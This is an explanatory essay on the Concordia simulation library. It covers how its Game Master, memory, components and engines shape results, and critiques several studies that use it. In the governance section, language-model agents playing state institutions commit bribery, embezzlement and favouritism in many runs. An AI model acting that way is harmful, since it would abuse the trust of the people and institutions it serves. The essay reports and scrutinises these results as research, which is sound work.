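The world state has two parts. One is the Game Master's memory, a growing list of sentences about what has happened. The sentences can describe anything, such as a leaking boat or a quarrel between neighbours, but they may contradict each other. The other is a set of grounded variables, which are quantities such as money, possessions or votes that the Game Master tracks explicitly and checks for validity. If an agent tries to pay with money it doesn't have, the Game Master can refuse the payment and tell the agent. The experimenter chooses what to ground. In a study of overfishing, they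 would ground the fish stock and the catches but could leave the weather in prose.

A language model can still do the arithmetic for a grounded variable. Concordia's Inventory component, which tracks possessions, used a language model to reason about how an event changes them. According to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of gdm-concordia* (2025), a copy of the library's older release notes, the developers improved the prompt for this calculation in June 2024. In September they added an option that stops the component from increasing the amount of an item, but left it off by default to preserve the old behaviour. With the option off, a language model's mistake could create goods from nothing. A modeller who needs exact totals can write the subtraction in Python instead.

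### Memory and components

Each agent and the Game Master have an associative memory, which stores sentences and finds them by meaning. A question about fish can therefore retrieve "Tomas came home with empty nets", although the two share no important word. A program called a text embedder converts each sentence into a list of numbers, and sentences with similar meanings get similar lists. According to *A library for generative social simulation*, the introduction to Concordia's code repository, users need to supply an embedder as well as a language model.

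Smallville's program also weighed how recent and how important each memory was. One of Concordia's memory components did the same until October 2024, when the developers made it retrieve by similarity alone. In their notes, copied on Ecosyste.ms, they warned that many agents used this component and might now behave differently. An old experiment could therefore give different results on a newer version of the library, even with the same language model and character descriptions.

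Memory affects an agent's actions through components. In the 2023 design, a component holds a short text about one aspect of the agent, such as "Ines is worried about the winter". To update the text, the program retrieves relevant memories and prompts the language model to summarise them or draw a conclusion from them. A component can also read other components or run ordinary code. A hunger component, for example, could count calories and turn the total into the word "hungry".

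The library's example agents use three components based on the work of James March and Johan Olsen, two scholars of organisations. March and Olsen proposed that people generally act as though they had asked themselves what kind of situation they are in, what kind of person they are, and what a person like that does in such a situation. For Ines, the first component might produce "The lake is nearly empty" and the second "Ines is a cautious fisher who wants her children to fish here". The third component combines these into "A cautious fisher takes only a little when the lake is nearly empty", and the language model then writes Ines's action.

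Unlike a standard economic model, this procedure does not require Ines to maximise a profit or a score. That depends on which components the experimenter chooses, and the library also includes a "rational" agent.

### The four sampling equations

Vezhnevets and colleagues describe the whole process with four equations, each of which draws a text at random from a language model. Let $p$ be the language model's probabilities for its next piece of text, $z_t$ the texts in an agent's components at time $t$, and $m_t$ the agent's memory. Each function $f$ arranges its inputs into a prompt. The agent's attempted action is

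$$a_t \sim p(\,\cdot \mid f^{a}(z_t))$$

In the simplest case, $f^a$ concatenates the component texts. The equation has no separate term for observations or memory because both affect the action through the components. If an agent has seen an empty lake but no component retrieves that memory, the observation doesn't affect what the agent does.

The second equation refreshes component $k$ from the memory and the current texts of all components:

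$$z^{k}_{t+1} \sim p(\,\cdot \mid f^{k}(z_t, m_t))$$

The program does not have to refresh every component after every action. A component for an agent's character can stay the same for days, which saves language-model calls and makes behaviour more consistent.

The Game Master has components too, but they describe the world, for example who is where and how much money each player has. With $z^{\mathrm{GM}}_t$ for their texts, the third equation turns an attempted action into an event:

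$$e_t \sim p(\,\cdot \mid f^{e}(z^{\mathrm{GM}}_t),\, a_t)$$

The event is a sentence such as "Mara rows out and lands 30 kg of fish". The Game Master adds it to its memory and refreshes its own components with the second equation. It can then produce an observation for player $i$ from the updated state:

$$o^{i}_{t+1} \sim p(\,\cdot \mid f^{o}(z^{\mathrm{GM}}_{t+1}))$$

If the Game Master judges that a player did not notice the event, that player receives no observation.

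The first two equations together implement $\pi_i$, the rule that gives an agent's action from its observation and memory. The third equation and the refresh that follows it make up $U$, and the fourth is $O_i$. Every stage can involve chance, including the environment's response, so two runs may end in different worlds even if the agents attempt the same actions. An experimenter can remove some of this variation by replacing a draw with code, such as using a fixed subtraction instead of the language model to determine how much of a fish stock is left.

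The third equation also takes one action at a time, whereas $U$ took the actions of all $N$ agents together. Concordia therefore needs a rule for whose action comes first.

### One turn in the 2023 code

In the original program, players act one after another within a time step, in a fixed or shuffled order. Each turn goes as follows:

1. The Game Master refreshes its components.
2. Each of these components supplies a partial state, the part of its information that the player whose turn it is may see. The player receives these texts as observations and stores them in memory.
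3. The player's components refresh, and the language model writes an attempted action.
4. The Game Master's components receive the attempt before anything has happened, so they can prepare for it.
5. The program puts the state of the world and the attempt into a prompt. The language model reasons through the result in a few intermediate steps and writes the event.
6. The Game Master stores the event, and its components respond, for example by changing a grounded variable.

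The next player's turn then starts again from the first step. When everyone has acted, the clock moves forward.

The partial state gives each player a different view. A component that tracks money stores every balance but can show each player only their own. A player may also learn about an event outside their own turn, for example if another fisher rams their boat. *Doing Things with Words* used a component called Direct Effect Externality to determine whether and how an action affects other agents.

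### Three fishers and one lake

Suppose Mara, Tomas and Ines fish in a lake that holds 50 kg of fish. The Game Master tracks the stock and each fisher's catch as grounded variables. Python code subtracts each catch from the stock and refuses any catch larger than the stock. The Game Master shows everyone the stock but keeps each catch private, so when Mara catches fish, the others see only that the stock has fallen.

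| Fisher | Stock observed | Attempted catch | Event | Stock afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mara | 50 kg | 30 kg | Mara lands 30 kg | 20 kg |
| Tomas | 20 kg | 25 kg | There are too few fish, and Tomas lands nothing | 20 kg |
| Ines | 20 kg | 5 kg | Ines lands 5 kg | 15 kg |

Mara acts first and takes more than half the fish. Tomas then observes 20 kg, but his memory includes a promise to deliver 25 kg to a restaurant, so the language model writes that he tries to catch 25 kg. The code compares 25 with 20 and rejects the catch, so the stock doesn't change. Ines also observes 20 kg. Her situation component describes the lake as nearly empty, and she takes only 5 kg. If breeding then increases the remaining stock by a fifth, Mara will observe 18 kg at the start of the next step.

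Nobody has told Ines that Mara went fishing. Mara's catch affects her only through the stock, so the interaction is state-mediated. A smaller catch by Mara can even leave Ines with a smaller stock to observe. If Mara had taken only 10 kg, Tomas would have found 40 kg and landed the 25 kg he wanted, leaving 15 kg for Ines to see.

That result depends on how the Game Master handles an impossible attempt. If it had let Tomas take whatever was left after Mara's large catch, he would have caught 20 kg, leaving none for Ines. Both rules prevent a negative stock, and an experimenter could defend either.

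### Acting in turn or at the same time

Mara benefits from going first. Shuffling the order spreads this advantage among the agents over many steps, but in any single step, only the agent who goes first sees the full lake before others have taken from it.

The 2025 version of the library lets experimenters choose between several engines, which are programs that run the loop between the players and the Game Master. *Multi-Actor Generative Artificial Intelligence as a Game Engine* (Vezhnevets, Matyas and colleagues, 2025) describes three ways of running this loop. A sequential engine gives players turns, either in a set order or in one that the Game Master generates as it goes. A simultaneous engine has all players act within the same time step, as when traders submit their orders together. In asynchronous operation, each player acts independently, which suits a simulation of social media.

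With the simultaneous engine, all three fishers would observe 50 kg. Suppose Mara again tries to take 30 kg and Tomas 25 kg, while Ines, who now sees a well-stocked lake, tries to take 15 kg. Together they want 70 kg, so the Game Master has to decide who gets what. If it handles the attempts in the same order and refuses any that exceed the remaining stock, Mara gets 30 kg, Tomas gets nothing, Ines gets 15 kg and 5 kg is left. If it shares the fish in proportion to the attempts, the fishers get about 21, 18 and 11 kg and the lake is empty. When they took turns, 15 kg was left. An experimenter comparing how well two language models conserve a resource therefore has to use the same engine and rule for both.

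Simultaneous choice is different from concurrent computation, in which a computer works on several actions at once to save time. If each turn takes seven calls to a language model, three fishers need 21 calls per step and a thousand need 7,000, which would take hours to run one after another.

However, concurrent computation can make the world state inconsistent. Suppose one process handles Mara's 30 kg catch while another handles Tomas's 25 kg catch, and both read the stock as 50 kg before either changes it. Each process accepts its catch. The first subtracts 30 and records 20 kg. The second then subtracts 25 from the 50 it read earlier and overwrites the record with 25 kg. The fishers have landed 55 kg from a lake that held 50, and the record shows 25 kg still in the water. Events written in prose can conflict in the same way. For example, Mara buys the last net in the shop in one event,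 and Tomas buys it in another. Each event makes sense alone, but both go into the Game Master's memory.

The 2023 code had a setting for concurrent action, which Vezhnevets and colleagues warned could produce inconsistencies. The developers removed it in September 2024 because it was unused, according to Ecosyste.ms' copy of the release notes. That same month, they made the Inventory component safe for several processes to use at once.

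Programmers usually prevent such errors with a lock, which lets only one process at a time read and change a record. This works well for a subtraction that takes a fraction of a millisecond, but when a language model needs several seconds to write the event, everyone else has to wait, which loses much of the time saved by running in parallel. A sensible compromise is to let all the players prepare their actions in parallel, since each uses only their own memory and observations, and then resolve the actions in one place.

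Asynchronous operation makes that compromise harder, because there is no point at which all the actions have been submitted. In 2025, Vezhnevets and colleagues already described this mode as supported, but Google DeepMind's *Releases* (2026), the library's release notes, list an asynchronous engine among the additions in version 2.4.0, from March 2026. The same version removed a lock from that engine and made the Game Master responsible for preventing conflicts. It also included a forum component for social media simulations that already protects against them. An experimenter who wants asynchronous fishers would have to make sure that the component tracking the stock has the same protection.

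Before version 2.3.0, released in February 2026, Concordia's memory could discard an action as a duplicate if it was identical to one from an earlier round. The part of the program that resolves events then used out-of-date information. For example, if Ines takes 5 kg every day, her second attempt is worded exactly like her first. Such repetition is common in experiments on shared resources, especially once a group has settled into a steady routine. Anyone relying on results from such experiments run on an affected version should check that the recorded stock matches the catches.

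### The Game Master as a configurable entity

Concordia introduced the engines in July 2025 as part of a wider redesign. The 2023 Game Master already had components, but its code also set the order of steps in a turn. In version 2, the engine runs the loop, and the Game Master is an entity like any player.

An entity in this design is little more than a name and a collection of components. The pattern comes from video games, where a programmer can build a door or a dragon by attaching different components to the same kind of empty container. An entity can represent a person, but it can also represent a company, with components for its accounts, or a court, with components for its proceedings.

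The engine makes two main requests of an entity: to observe something or to act. When it requests an action, any number of context components contribute information, such as relevant memories, a plan or an answer to one of March and Olsen's questions. A single acting component combines these contributions and returns one action. The context components then receive that action and can update themselves. Because an entity has only one acting component, it takes at most one action per step, but a step can represent a second or a year.

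The Game Master uses the same machinery for different work. Its output may be an observation for a player, the name of the player who acts next, or the event that follows from an attempt. The release notes mention separate components for these tasks, so an experimenter can change one without rewriting the others. In the fishing example, an experimenter could replace the component that resolves events, so that Tomas gets the last 20 kg, without changing the fishers or their observations. Since version 2.3.0, the Game Master can also use a different language model from the players, which helps measure how much of a result comes from the Game Master.

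Later changes have given experimenters more control over what players see. The Game Master has access to the whole world state, so a language model writing an observation for Ines might mention that Mara's boat is heavy with fish, even though Ines could not have seen it. Ines would then be responding to leaked information as well as to the stock. In August 2025, the developers replaced some of the language-model calls that produce and distribute observations with simple text editing. For version 2.4.0, Google DeepMind also lists a filter that can limit events by location or player, and an option to turn off language-model observations to prevent leaks. Turning off these observations is safer for a study of influence through a shared state, because the experimenter can then list all the information available to each player.

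Vezhnevets and colleagues also intended the redesign to divide the work between engineers, who write and test components, and designers, who combine them into scenarios, often without writing new code. Ready-made combinations, called prefabs, provide starting points. According to the 2025 paper, the same framework can support anything from a conversation between two people to an economy with thousands of agents. The paper explains why the design should allow such simulations but reports no experiment at either scale.

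### Three kinds of user

Vezhnevets and colleagues distinguish three purposes for a Concordia scenario, adapting a 2004 essay by the game designer Ron Edwards on why people play role-playing games. An Evaluationist wants to find out which AI system performs better, a Dramatist wants a good story, and a Simulationist wants a model of how something works in the real world. The labels describe what a user wants from a particular scenario, so the same person may fit different labels at different times.

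The same lake would need a different Game Master for each purpose. Evaluationists need every competitor to face the same stock, neighbours and scoring. Dramatists might welcome it if Tomas, about to lose his restaurant contract, found a hidden shoal at dusk. That would ruin an experiment for Simulationists, because the fish would have been added to serve the plot. They want the stock to follow the same rule however desperate Tomas is, and would ideally check the results against real fisheries.

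A contest at NeurIPS 2024, a large machine-learning conference, used Concordia for Evaluationist purposes. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) reports that 197 people made 878 submission attempts and 25 teams entered final agents. The contest had one official language model, Gemma 2 9B, so the entries competed mainly on how their agents used it. A reward model, itself based on a language model, scored each agent from the outcomes the Game Master generated. The scores therefore measured success in a world that a language model partly generated, which is reasonable for a ranking as long as every team faces the same world.

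*Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change* (2026) is closer to the Simulationist purpose. It reconstructs laboratory experiments from social psychology as a series of scenes, each of which fixes the place, the minor characters and the events for one phase of the experiment. Actors can describe their intentions freely, but the Game Master keeps the consequences within the experimental procedure, much as an experimenter in a real laboratory decides when the next task begins. The more the scenes fix in advance, the less of what happens can count as emergent.

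Vezhnevets and colleagues accept that no scenario can serve all three purposes equally well. Rules flexible enough for a satisfying story can undermine the physical consistency that a Simulationist needs. They argue that one library can still support all three, much as one game engine can run both a shooting game and a puzzle. That is plausible for the software, but readers can't learn much about how an experiment worked just from knowing that it used Concordia, because the Game Masters in two studies may turn actions into events in almost entirely different ways.

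### How agents talk

In Concordia, everything an agent does, including speaking, goes to the Game Master as an attempted action. Agents have no private channel to each other, so they talk in conversations that the Game Master stages as events.

Suppose Ines decides to ask Tomas to leave some fish for the spring. The Game Master turns this into an event in which she finds him on the quay. In the 2023 design, a component can then start a nested game, a smaller simulation inside the main one, with its own Game Master. Only Ines and Tomas take part, and time moves in shorter steps, since a conversation lasts minutes while a step in the main simulation may last hours. They speak in turn, and each receives the other's words as observations. When the conversation ends, the main Game Master receives a record of it and the main simulation resumes. Mara learns about the conversation only if the Game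 Master lets her overhear it or someone tells her later.

Nested games are useful beyond conversation because they let an experimenter simulate one part of the world in detail without slowing down the rest. They also need rules for when to stop. According to Ecosyste.ms' copy of the notes, early conversations very often ran much too long. The developers improved the stopping conditions in June 2024 and three months later gave conversation scenes a default limit of three steps.

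The Game Master also has to prevent one player's words from determining another player's actions. Ines might attempt to "persuade Tomas to stay ashore". If the language model wrote that she succeeded, it would have made Tomas's decision for him. *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt* (2026) uses a consent check to prevent this in its Concordia simulations, where agents represent government institutions and the Game Master delivers messages between them.

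A line of dialogue reaches its addressee as speech, so it is a direct message even though it passes through the Game Master. If Tomas takes less fish the next morning, he may be responding to the low stock, to Ines's request or to both, and an experimenter can't tell which from the catches alone. To isolate the effect of the stock, the experimenter has to prevent conversation, for example by limiting each action to a number of kilograms. A multiple-choice list like the one in *Doing Things with Words* would also work if none of the options involves speaking to someone.

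## How much of a Concordia result comes from the Game Master?

Suppose Mara, Tomas and Ines fish in a much larger lake, and its stock stays high for a month. They may have learned restraint, or the language model behind the Game Master may have reduced their catch by writing in storms and torn nets. If each of them tries to land 25 kg a day, they make 90 attempts in 30 days. If the Game Master makes one attempt in ten fail, 225 kg of fish stay in the water although nobody tried to spare them. A chart of the stock would look the same if the fishers had chosen to catch less.

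Counting attempts instead of catches would expose this error, but only at first, because each failure goes into a fisher's memory and can return in a later prompt. Tomas may remember two torn nets and attempt less, in which case the Game Master's narration has changed his attempts too.

### Outcomes, observers, scenes and turns

Besides writing outcomes, the Game Master decides who notices an event. Vezhnevets and colleagues describe how a designer can use this deliberately in fiction, by telling the villain about later events but not the hero. In a fishing study, the Game Master decides whether anyone sees Mara come home with an overloaded boat. Many stories end with the culprit being found out. If the language model reproduces that pattern, other characters will regularly discover Mara's overfishing and think less of her, and an experimenter might conclude that reputation protects the lake.

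Scenes can add memories to the agents, which affects the result before anyone acts. The order of turns also matters, as it did on the 50 kg lake. When a language model picks the next player, it may give the advantage of going first to whichever player seems to suit the plot.

Code removes much of this freedom. A Python rule that subtracts each catch from the stock treats Mara and Tomas alike, and a reader can check it. But most environments combine code with a language model, according to Vezhnevets and colleagues. If Ines tries to "take a modest catch", a language model has to turn those words into a number before the code can subtract it. Whether it chooses 5 kg or 10 kg partly determines the outcome.

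### Corruption in simulated governments

The governance simulations in *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt* (March 2026) use a Game Master meant only to react. Each agent plays a public institution, such as a treasury or a parliament, under one of three stylised systems. The "communist" system has 21 institutions and a concentrated executive. The "socialist" system has 23, including an elected parliament and a constitutional court, and the "federal" system has 28 and resembles the United States. The Game Master has no preferred outcome in its prompt, and it does not introduce corrupt events or change the agents' decisions. Its only structural intervention is the consent check, which stops one institution from forcing another to act.

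Six language models played the institutions, with 8 to 12 runs for each combination of model and system. Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, then judged the transcripts in segments. A run counts as showing core corruption if at least one segment contains a sufficiently clear and serious case of bribery, embezzlement, favouritism or one of five similar abuses. These are the percentages of runs that did:

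| Model | Communist | Socialist | Federal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 75 | 30 | 42 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 10 | 0 | 60 |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B | 70 | 50 | 60 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 90 | 80 | 70 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 100 | 80 | 100 |

The table gives little support for the paper's main conclusion that the system of government matters more than the model, except where a model has already reached the ceiling. Even without the 4B Qwen model, which reached 100 percent under every system, changing the model within one system moves the rate by up to 90 points, compared with at most 60 points for changing the system within one model. The ranking of systems also differs between models, since GPT-5 mini did worst under the communist template and Claude under the federal one. With about ten runs per cell, the uncertainty is large, and the 95 percent interval for Claude's 60 percent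 goes from 26 to 88 percent.

The socialist template had the lowest rate for four of the six models, so there may be an effect to explain. The paper acknowledges that it could come from the Game Master. A Game Master that only reacts still delivers the institutions' messages, resolves contested actions and updates the state that everyone reads. Under the default settings it also chooses who acts next, and a run has at most 40 steps. If each step is one institution's turn, a federal institution acts once or twice on average, so the Game Master's choices may determine whether the audit office acts at all.

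The measure can also pick up the Game Master's writing, because a run counts as corrupt no matter who wrote the incriminating passage. One of the paper's examples of bribery is black-market fuel syndicates paying off transport officers. No agent plays a syndicate or an officer, so a passage like that could come from the Game Master's narration as easily as from an agent's action. One qualifying segment is enough, so longer narration from the Game Master gives the judge more chances to find one.

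The judge was reasonably accurate. On 200 segments that people also labelled, the human majority agreed with 82 percent of the cases it flagged, and it caught 74 percent of the cases they found. The experimenters also removed the names of the political systems from the prompts and, separately, moved the simulation to a stock market. GPT-5 mini, the only model they used for these checks, still produced similar failures. This suggests that political labels don't fully explain the failures, but neither check tested the Game Master's influence.

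The study also cannot show the effect of a shared state alone, because in some settings the institutions could send each other private messages.

### Attitude change in fixed scenes

*Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change*, from April 2026, uses scenes that leave the Game Master much less to decide. It recreates three psychology experiments. In the best known, from 1959, participants performed a dull task, and the experimenter then paid them to tell the next person that it was fun. Those who received $1 later rated the task as more enjoyable than those who received $20 did. According to Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, a small payment doesn't justify the lie, so people relieve their inner conflict by persuading themselves that it wasn't much of a lie.

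The simulation has four kinds of actor. Three of them work through a series of questions, and each series represents a different theory. The Festinger actor looks for any conflict among its attitudes, beliefs and behaviour. The Aronson actor considers only conflicts that threaten its view of itself as moral or competent. The Bem actor infers what it thinks from what it has done, using March and Olsen's three questions. The Minimal actor has no such series. All four run on the language model Gemma 2.

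In the second experiment, participants rate some products, choose one of two to keep and rate them again. People tend to raise their rating of the chosen product, especially when the choice was hard. In the third, participants learn that they must eat a dead earthworm and wait beside it for ten minutes. The experimenter then apologises for a mistake and says they can measure the worm instead. Most of the original participants ate it anyway. A comparison group could choose from the start.

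The table shows the average change in the chosen product's rating, enjoyment of the dull task on a scale from −5 to 5, and the share who ate the worm. The simulations raised the payments to $5 and $200. Each simulated figure comes from 50 runs.

| | Rating change, hard choice | Rating change, easy choice | Enjoyment, small payment | Enjoyment, large payment | Ate worm, assigned | Ate worm, free choice |
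|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.86 | 0.47 | 1.35 | −0.05 | 80% | 0% |
| Festinger actor | 1.18 | 0.15 | 0.92 | 0.09 | 60% | 22% |
| Aronson actor | 1.55 | 0.29 | 0.77 | 0.39 | 78% | 20% |
| Bem actor | 1.45 | −0.50 | 0.94 | −0.02 | 86% | 8% |
| Minimal actor | 0.20 | 0.02 | 1.15 | 1.33 | 0% | 0% |

All three theory-based actors reproduced the direction of every effect, but only after the researchers had repeatedly changed the scenes, a process the paper calls stabilisation. In early runs of the dull task, actors treated turning pegs as meditation or as a challenge to their concentration. In response, the researchers had the simulated experimenter say that the task tested no skill, narrowed the question about what the actor does next, and inserted a memory of finding the task tedious. They also added memories that $5 was very little and $200 very generous, because otherwise the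 actors' wish to help a stressed experimenter outweighed the money.

In the product experiment, actors raised political objections to consumer technology, worried about surveillance and distrusted the manufacturers, so the experimenters defined desirability as net usefulness and added a memory that the actor had no ethical concerns about the study. In the worm experiment, some actors criticised the treatment of animals or the study's ethics, partly because of the scene before the laboratory. The experimenters had started everyone in a library, thinking it neutral. Although the library had nothing to do with worms, the setting, together with signing up for a study, led actors to behave like academics. Letting each actor start somewhere that suited their character removed that bias.

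The scenes also prevent the actors from deciding whether to lie. A participant in the 1959 experiment could refuse, but the simulation gives the actor a memory of having agreed, which a consent check would prevent. The Game Master then plays Bob, the next participant, who acts pleasantly surprised and mentions a friend who found the task boring.

Even so, the scenes cannot be the whole explanation. The Minimal actor went through the same scenes with the same inserted memories, but enjoyed the task slightly more for $200 than for $5, so the difference must come from the questions that the other actors worked through. This comparison favours the theory-based actors, because the experimenters kept adjusting the system until those actors produced the known effects and made no such effort for the Minimal actor. The Festinger actor's instructions also include the claim that people usually rationalise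 what they have done instead of reversing it, which is close to the result that the experiment is meant to produce. The study therefore shows that these agents and scenes together are sufficient to produce the effects, but not how often the effects would appear in scenes that nobody had tuned.

### A house-building economy with two kinds of agent

Another way to find out what Concordia contributes is to build the same world without it, as Dizaji (2024) did with a small economy in *Incentives to Build Houses, Trade Houses, or Trade House Building Skills*. Six agents collect wood, stone and iron, from which they can build houses. Three are skilled builders, and the other three can either buy houses from them or buy the skill to build their own.

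One version extends the AI-Economist, a simulator that uses multi-agent reinforcement learning. Its agents start with no knowledge of the economy and learn by trial and error which actions earn a higher numerical reward. A central planner, which learns the same way, sets their taxes. In the Concordia version, language models play the agents, and the Game Master also acts as the planner.

Dizaji compared three systems for spending the taxes on new resources. Under the "Full-Libertarian" system, each agent directs its own taxes to the resources it prefers. In the intermediate system, agents vote and the planner follows the result. Under the "Full-Utilitarian" system, the planner decides alone.

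Reinforcement-learning agents built the most houses, relative to how often they traded houses or skill, under the intermediate system. In Concordia, the result depended on the aim that Dizaji gave the Game Master. When the aim was to promote equality, agents seemed to build the most and trade the most skill under the Full-Utilitarian system. When it was to promote productivity, they built the most and traded the most houses and skill under the Full-Libertarian system. Dizaji finds agreement between the two methods only at a general level, in that both kinds of agent understood the rules well enough to act sensibly in the economy, apart from one hallucination in the Concordia runs.

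The disagreement is hard to interpret because the reinforcement-learning result is a ratio of building to trading, while the Concordia result is a set of amounts. The planners also had different aims, since none of the AI-Economist runs pursued equality alone or productivity alone. Each Concordia setting was run only once, so even the reversal between the two aims could be due to chance.

If the reversal is real, it has two possible causes. A Game Master given the aim of equality may tax the agents differently, and they may respond by building more, which would be an effect of policy. But the Game Master also determines the outcomes of the agents' actions, and the component that tracks their goods, houses, trades and taxes receives the aim as an input. The language model could therefore have written better outcomes for the poorer builders. Making the government and the Game Master separate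 entities, and keeping the aim out of the Game Master's prompt, would distinguish the two causes.

### The contest at NeurIPS

The Concordia contest, in which every entry ran on Gemma 2 9B, had five types of scenario that all reward cooperation:

- In Pub Coordination, friends try to end up in the same pub although they prefer different ones, and a pub may close unexpectedly.
- In Haggling, fruit merchants negotiate prices.
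- In Labor Collective Action, workers decide whether to strike, which pays only if enough of them join.
- In Reality Show, contestants talk and then play short games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying a partner but both lose if both do.
- In State Formation, the elders of two villages negotiate an alliance against raiders.

The organisers ran each agent in two modes to test how it coped with new partners. In resident mode, copies of the agent formed the majority, alongside a few background characters. In visitor mode, the agent was in the minority among background characters and had to work out how they behaved. The final evaluation used 14 scenarios that the teams had not seen, some with characters unwilling to cooperate.

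The organisers rescaled each score so that 0 was the worst possible result in a scenario and 1 the best. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* reports an average of 0.426, with large differences between scenarios. Only five agents did significantly better than a ready-made "rational agent". When a scenario called for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour, each requirement lowered the expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points.

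The agents did not generalise well. Several participants reported much higher scores during development than in the evaluation, which suggests that they had fitted their agents to the practice scenarios. The ranking also changed depending on which agents played together. When the top five entries and the rational agent later played one another, the entry that had come fourth won. The first-round leader finished last by Elo rating, a measure from chess based on wins and losses, though three other ranking methods put it fourth.

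Using the same model for every agent makes the contest fair, but it leaves unclear what the best agents were good at. Persuasion was the main ability that separated them from the rational agent, and when every character runs on Gemma 2 9B, persuading others means writing text that persuades Gemma 2 9B. Running the contest required no other language model, so the same one presumably wrote the Game Master's events too. An agent whose style suited that model could have had an advantage both with its partners and when the Game Master decided the results of its actions. Repeating the evaluation with a different model for the Game Master would show whether the ranking depends on which model fills that role.

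### Tests that would isolate the Game Master

One test is to vary the Game Master's model and the agents' model independently. With two models, an experimenter would run all four combinations. If the amount of corruption changes with the agents' model, whichever model runs the Game Master, the agents are the likelier source. If it changes with the Game Master's model instead, the experimenter has measured the Game Master's narration.

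Replacing the Game Master's judgement with code is a stricter test, and it suits numerical outcomes. If agents on the lake still limit their fishing when Python computes every catch, their restraint doesn't depend on the Game Master's judgement. If the restraint disappears, the result is harder to interpret, because coded rules usually also limit the actions that agents can take.

A third test replays the same action. Suppose the experimenter saves the moment when Tomas attempts 25 kg and the lake holds 20 kg, and submits it to the Game Master 100 times. If Tomas lands nothing in 60 replays and 20 kg in 40, the average is 8 kg and the standard deviation is about 10 kg. Tomas did the same thing each time, so the Game Master produced all of that variation. For an outcome $Y$ that follows from a state $s$ and an attempt $a$, the total variance splits into two parts:

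$$\operatorname{Var}(Y) = \mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}(Y \mid s, a)\big] + \operatorname{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid s, a]\big)$$

The first part is the average variation between replays. The second comes from differences between situations and attempts.

Replay works for single steps but not for a whole recorded run, because once an outcome differs, the agents' recorded later actions no longer respond to what happened. Replay also misses a consistent bias, because a Game Master that makes Tomas fail every time produces no variance. To find such a bias, the experimenter has to change a detail that shouldn't matter, for example by having Mara attempt what Tomas attempted. In the governance simulations, one could submit the same suspicious contract under the communist and the socialist template. If the Game Master writes a corrupt outcome more often under one of them, the Game Master contributes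 to the difference between the systems.

None of the four studies ran any of these tests cleanly. The governance study used six models, but its published command for a run sets only one model name, which suggests that the Game Master's model changed along with the agents'. The researchers also rebuilt the simulation in AutoGen, another framework for language-model agents, but report no results from it. They planned to switch off the Game Master's intermediate reasoning, but list that ablation as not yet run. The attitude-change study instead varied the agent, putting a Minimal actor into unchanged scenes. Dizaji's comparison comes closest to replacing the Game Master with code, but it replaced the agents at the same time.

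### Every model has a designer

A defender of these simulations can reply that no agent-based model has a neutral environment. Schelling decided where discontented counters move, and Williams and colleagues decided how many people the residents of Dewberry Hollow meet. Vezhnevets and colleagues similarly argue that how a designer configures a scenario determines what one can learn from it. *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change* treats the need to insert a memory of trusting the experimenter as informative, because it suggests that the original studies relied on a trust that their theories never mention.

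The reply is convincing for scenes, because an inserted memory is a sentence that readers can see and another experimenter can delete. It is less convincing for outcomes that a language model writes, because no one has written down the rule that determines when a Game Master lets a bribe succeed. That rule may also depend on details that no designer chose, such as a character's name or how such stories usually end. An experimenter who can't replace the rule with code can still estimate it from repeated decisions, much as Williams and colleagues estimated GPT-3.5's rule for staying at home.

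## What happens when agents share only a market or a resource?

In some simulations, ordinary code computes every outcome instead of a Game Master, and a language model only makes the decisions. Examples are EconAgent (the household economy from Itkin's tests), a series of experiments on price-setting, and a fishing simulation called GovSim. Agents see the effects of each other's decisions mostly as a number, such as a price or the weight of fish left in a lake. GovSim's agents can also talk, so an experimenter can stop them talking and see what changes.

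### Households and one price

In *EconAgent*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2023) used GPT-3.5 to simulate 100 households over 20 years. Every month, the model returned the probability that each household would work and the share of its savings and income that it wanted to spend on essential goods.

The prompt describes the agent's job and finances. For example, Adam Mills, a 40-year-old professional athlete in New York, can earn $84,144.58 this month, less than last month because of "the deflation of the labor market". The prompt also lists his spending, taxes and savings, along with the interest rate and the price of goods. Once a quarter, the model writes a short reflection on the state of the economy, which is included in later prompts.

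Adam never hears from another household. A household that works adds 168 units of goods, one for each hour of the month's work, to a common inventory $G$. The program adds up what all households want to buy at the current price, calls this $D$, and computes the imbalance

$$\bar{\varphi} = \frac{D - G}{\max(D, G)}$$

If demand exceeds supply, the price and wages rise by a random amount that can be larger when the shortage is larger. If goods are left over, both fall. So when many households decide to save, prices and wages drop, and everyone reads about the deflation in next month's prompts. Households then shop in random order, and the last ones may find the inventory empty.

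No firm in this economy hires or fires anyone. Every household can work every month, so the unemployment rate is the share of households that chose not to. Yet the prompt for a household that didn't work reads "you became unemployed and had no income". Li and colleagues chose this wording to make the model respond to the risk by working the next month. Unemployment mostly stayed between 2 and 12 percent, which they cite as a strength of the model, but the word "unemployed" may account for some of that stability.

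Another of their results depends even less on interaction. From March 2020 in simulated time, they added a sentence to every prompt saying that the government had declared a national emergency over COVID-19, and unemployment rose sharply. All households received the sentence at once, so unemployment could rise without any household affecting another, and GPT-3.5's training data probably included accounts of the 2020 layoffs.

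### Okun's law and the Phillips curve

Li and colleagues also checked the economy against two regularities found in real data. According to the Phillips curve, wages rise more slowly in years of high unemployment. According to Okun's law, output grows more slowly, or shrinks, when unemployment rises. Both should appear as negative correlations, where −1 means the points lie exactly on a falling line and 0 means no linear relation. The households produced correlations of −0.619 for the Phillips curve and −0.918 for Okun's law.

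Itkin rebuilt the market and replaced the language model with a coin toss, so that each household worked in a random half of all months. Although these households did not respond to anything in the market, their Okun correlation was −0.998, a closer fit to Okun's law than GPT-3.5 produced.

The explanation is in how the program calculates output. Every working household produces the same amount, and nothing else contributes, so real GDP (output valued at constant prices) is almost a linear function of employment. If $u_n$ is the unemployment rate in year $n$, the published definitions give

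$$\text{growth of real GDP} = -\,\frac{u_n - u_{n-1}}{1 - u_{n-1}}$$

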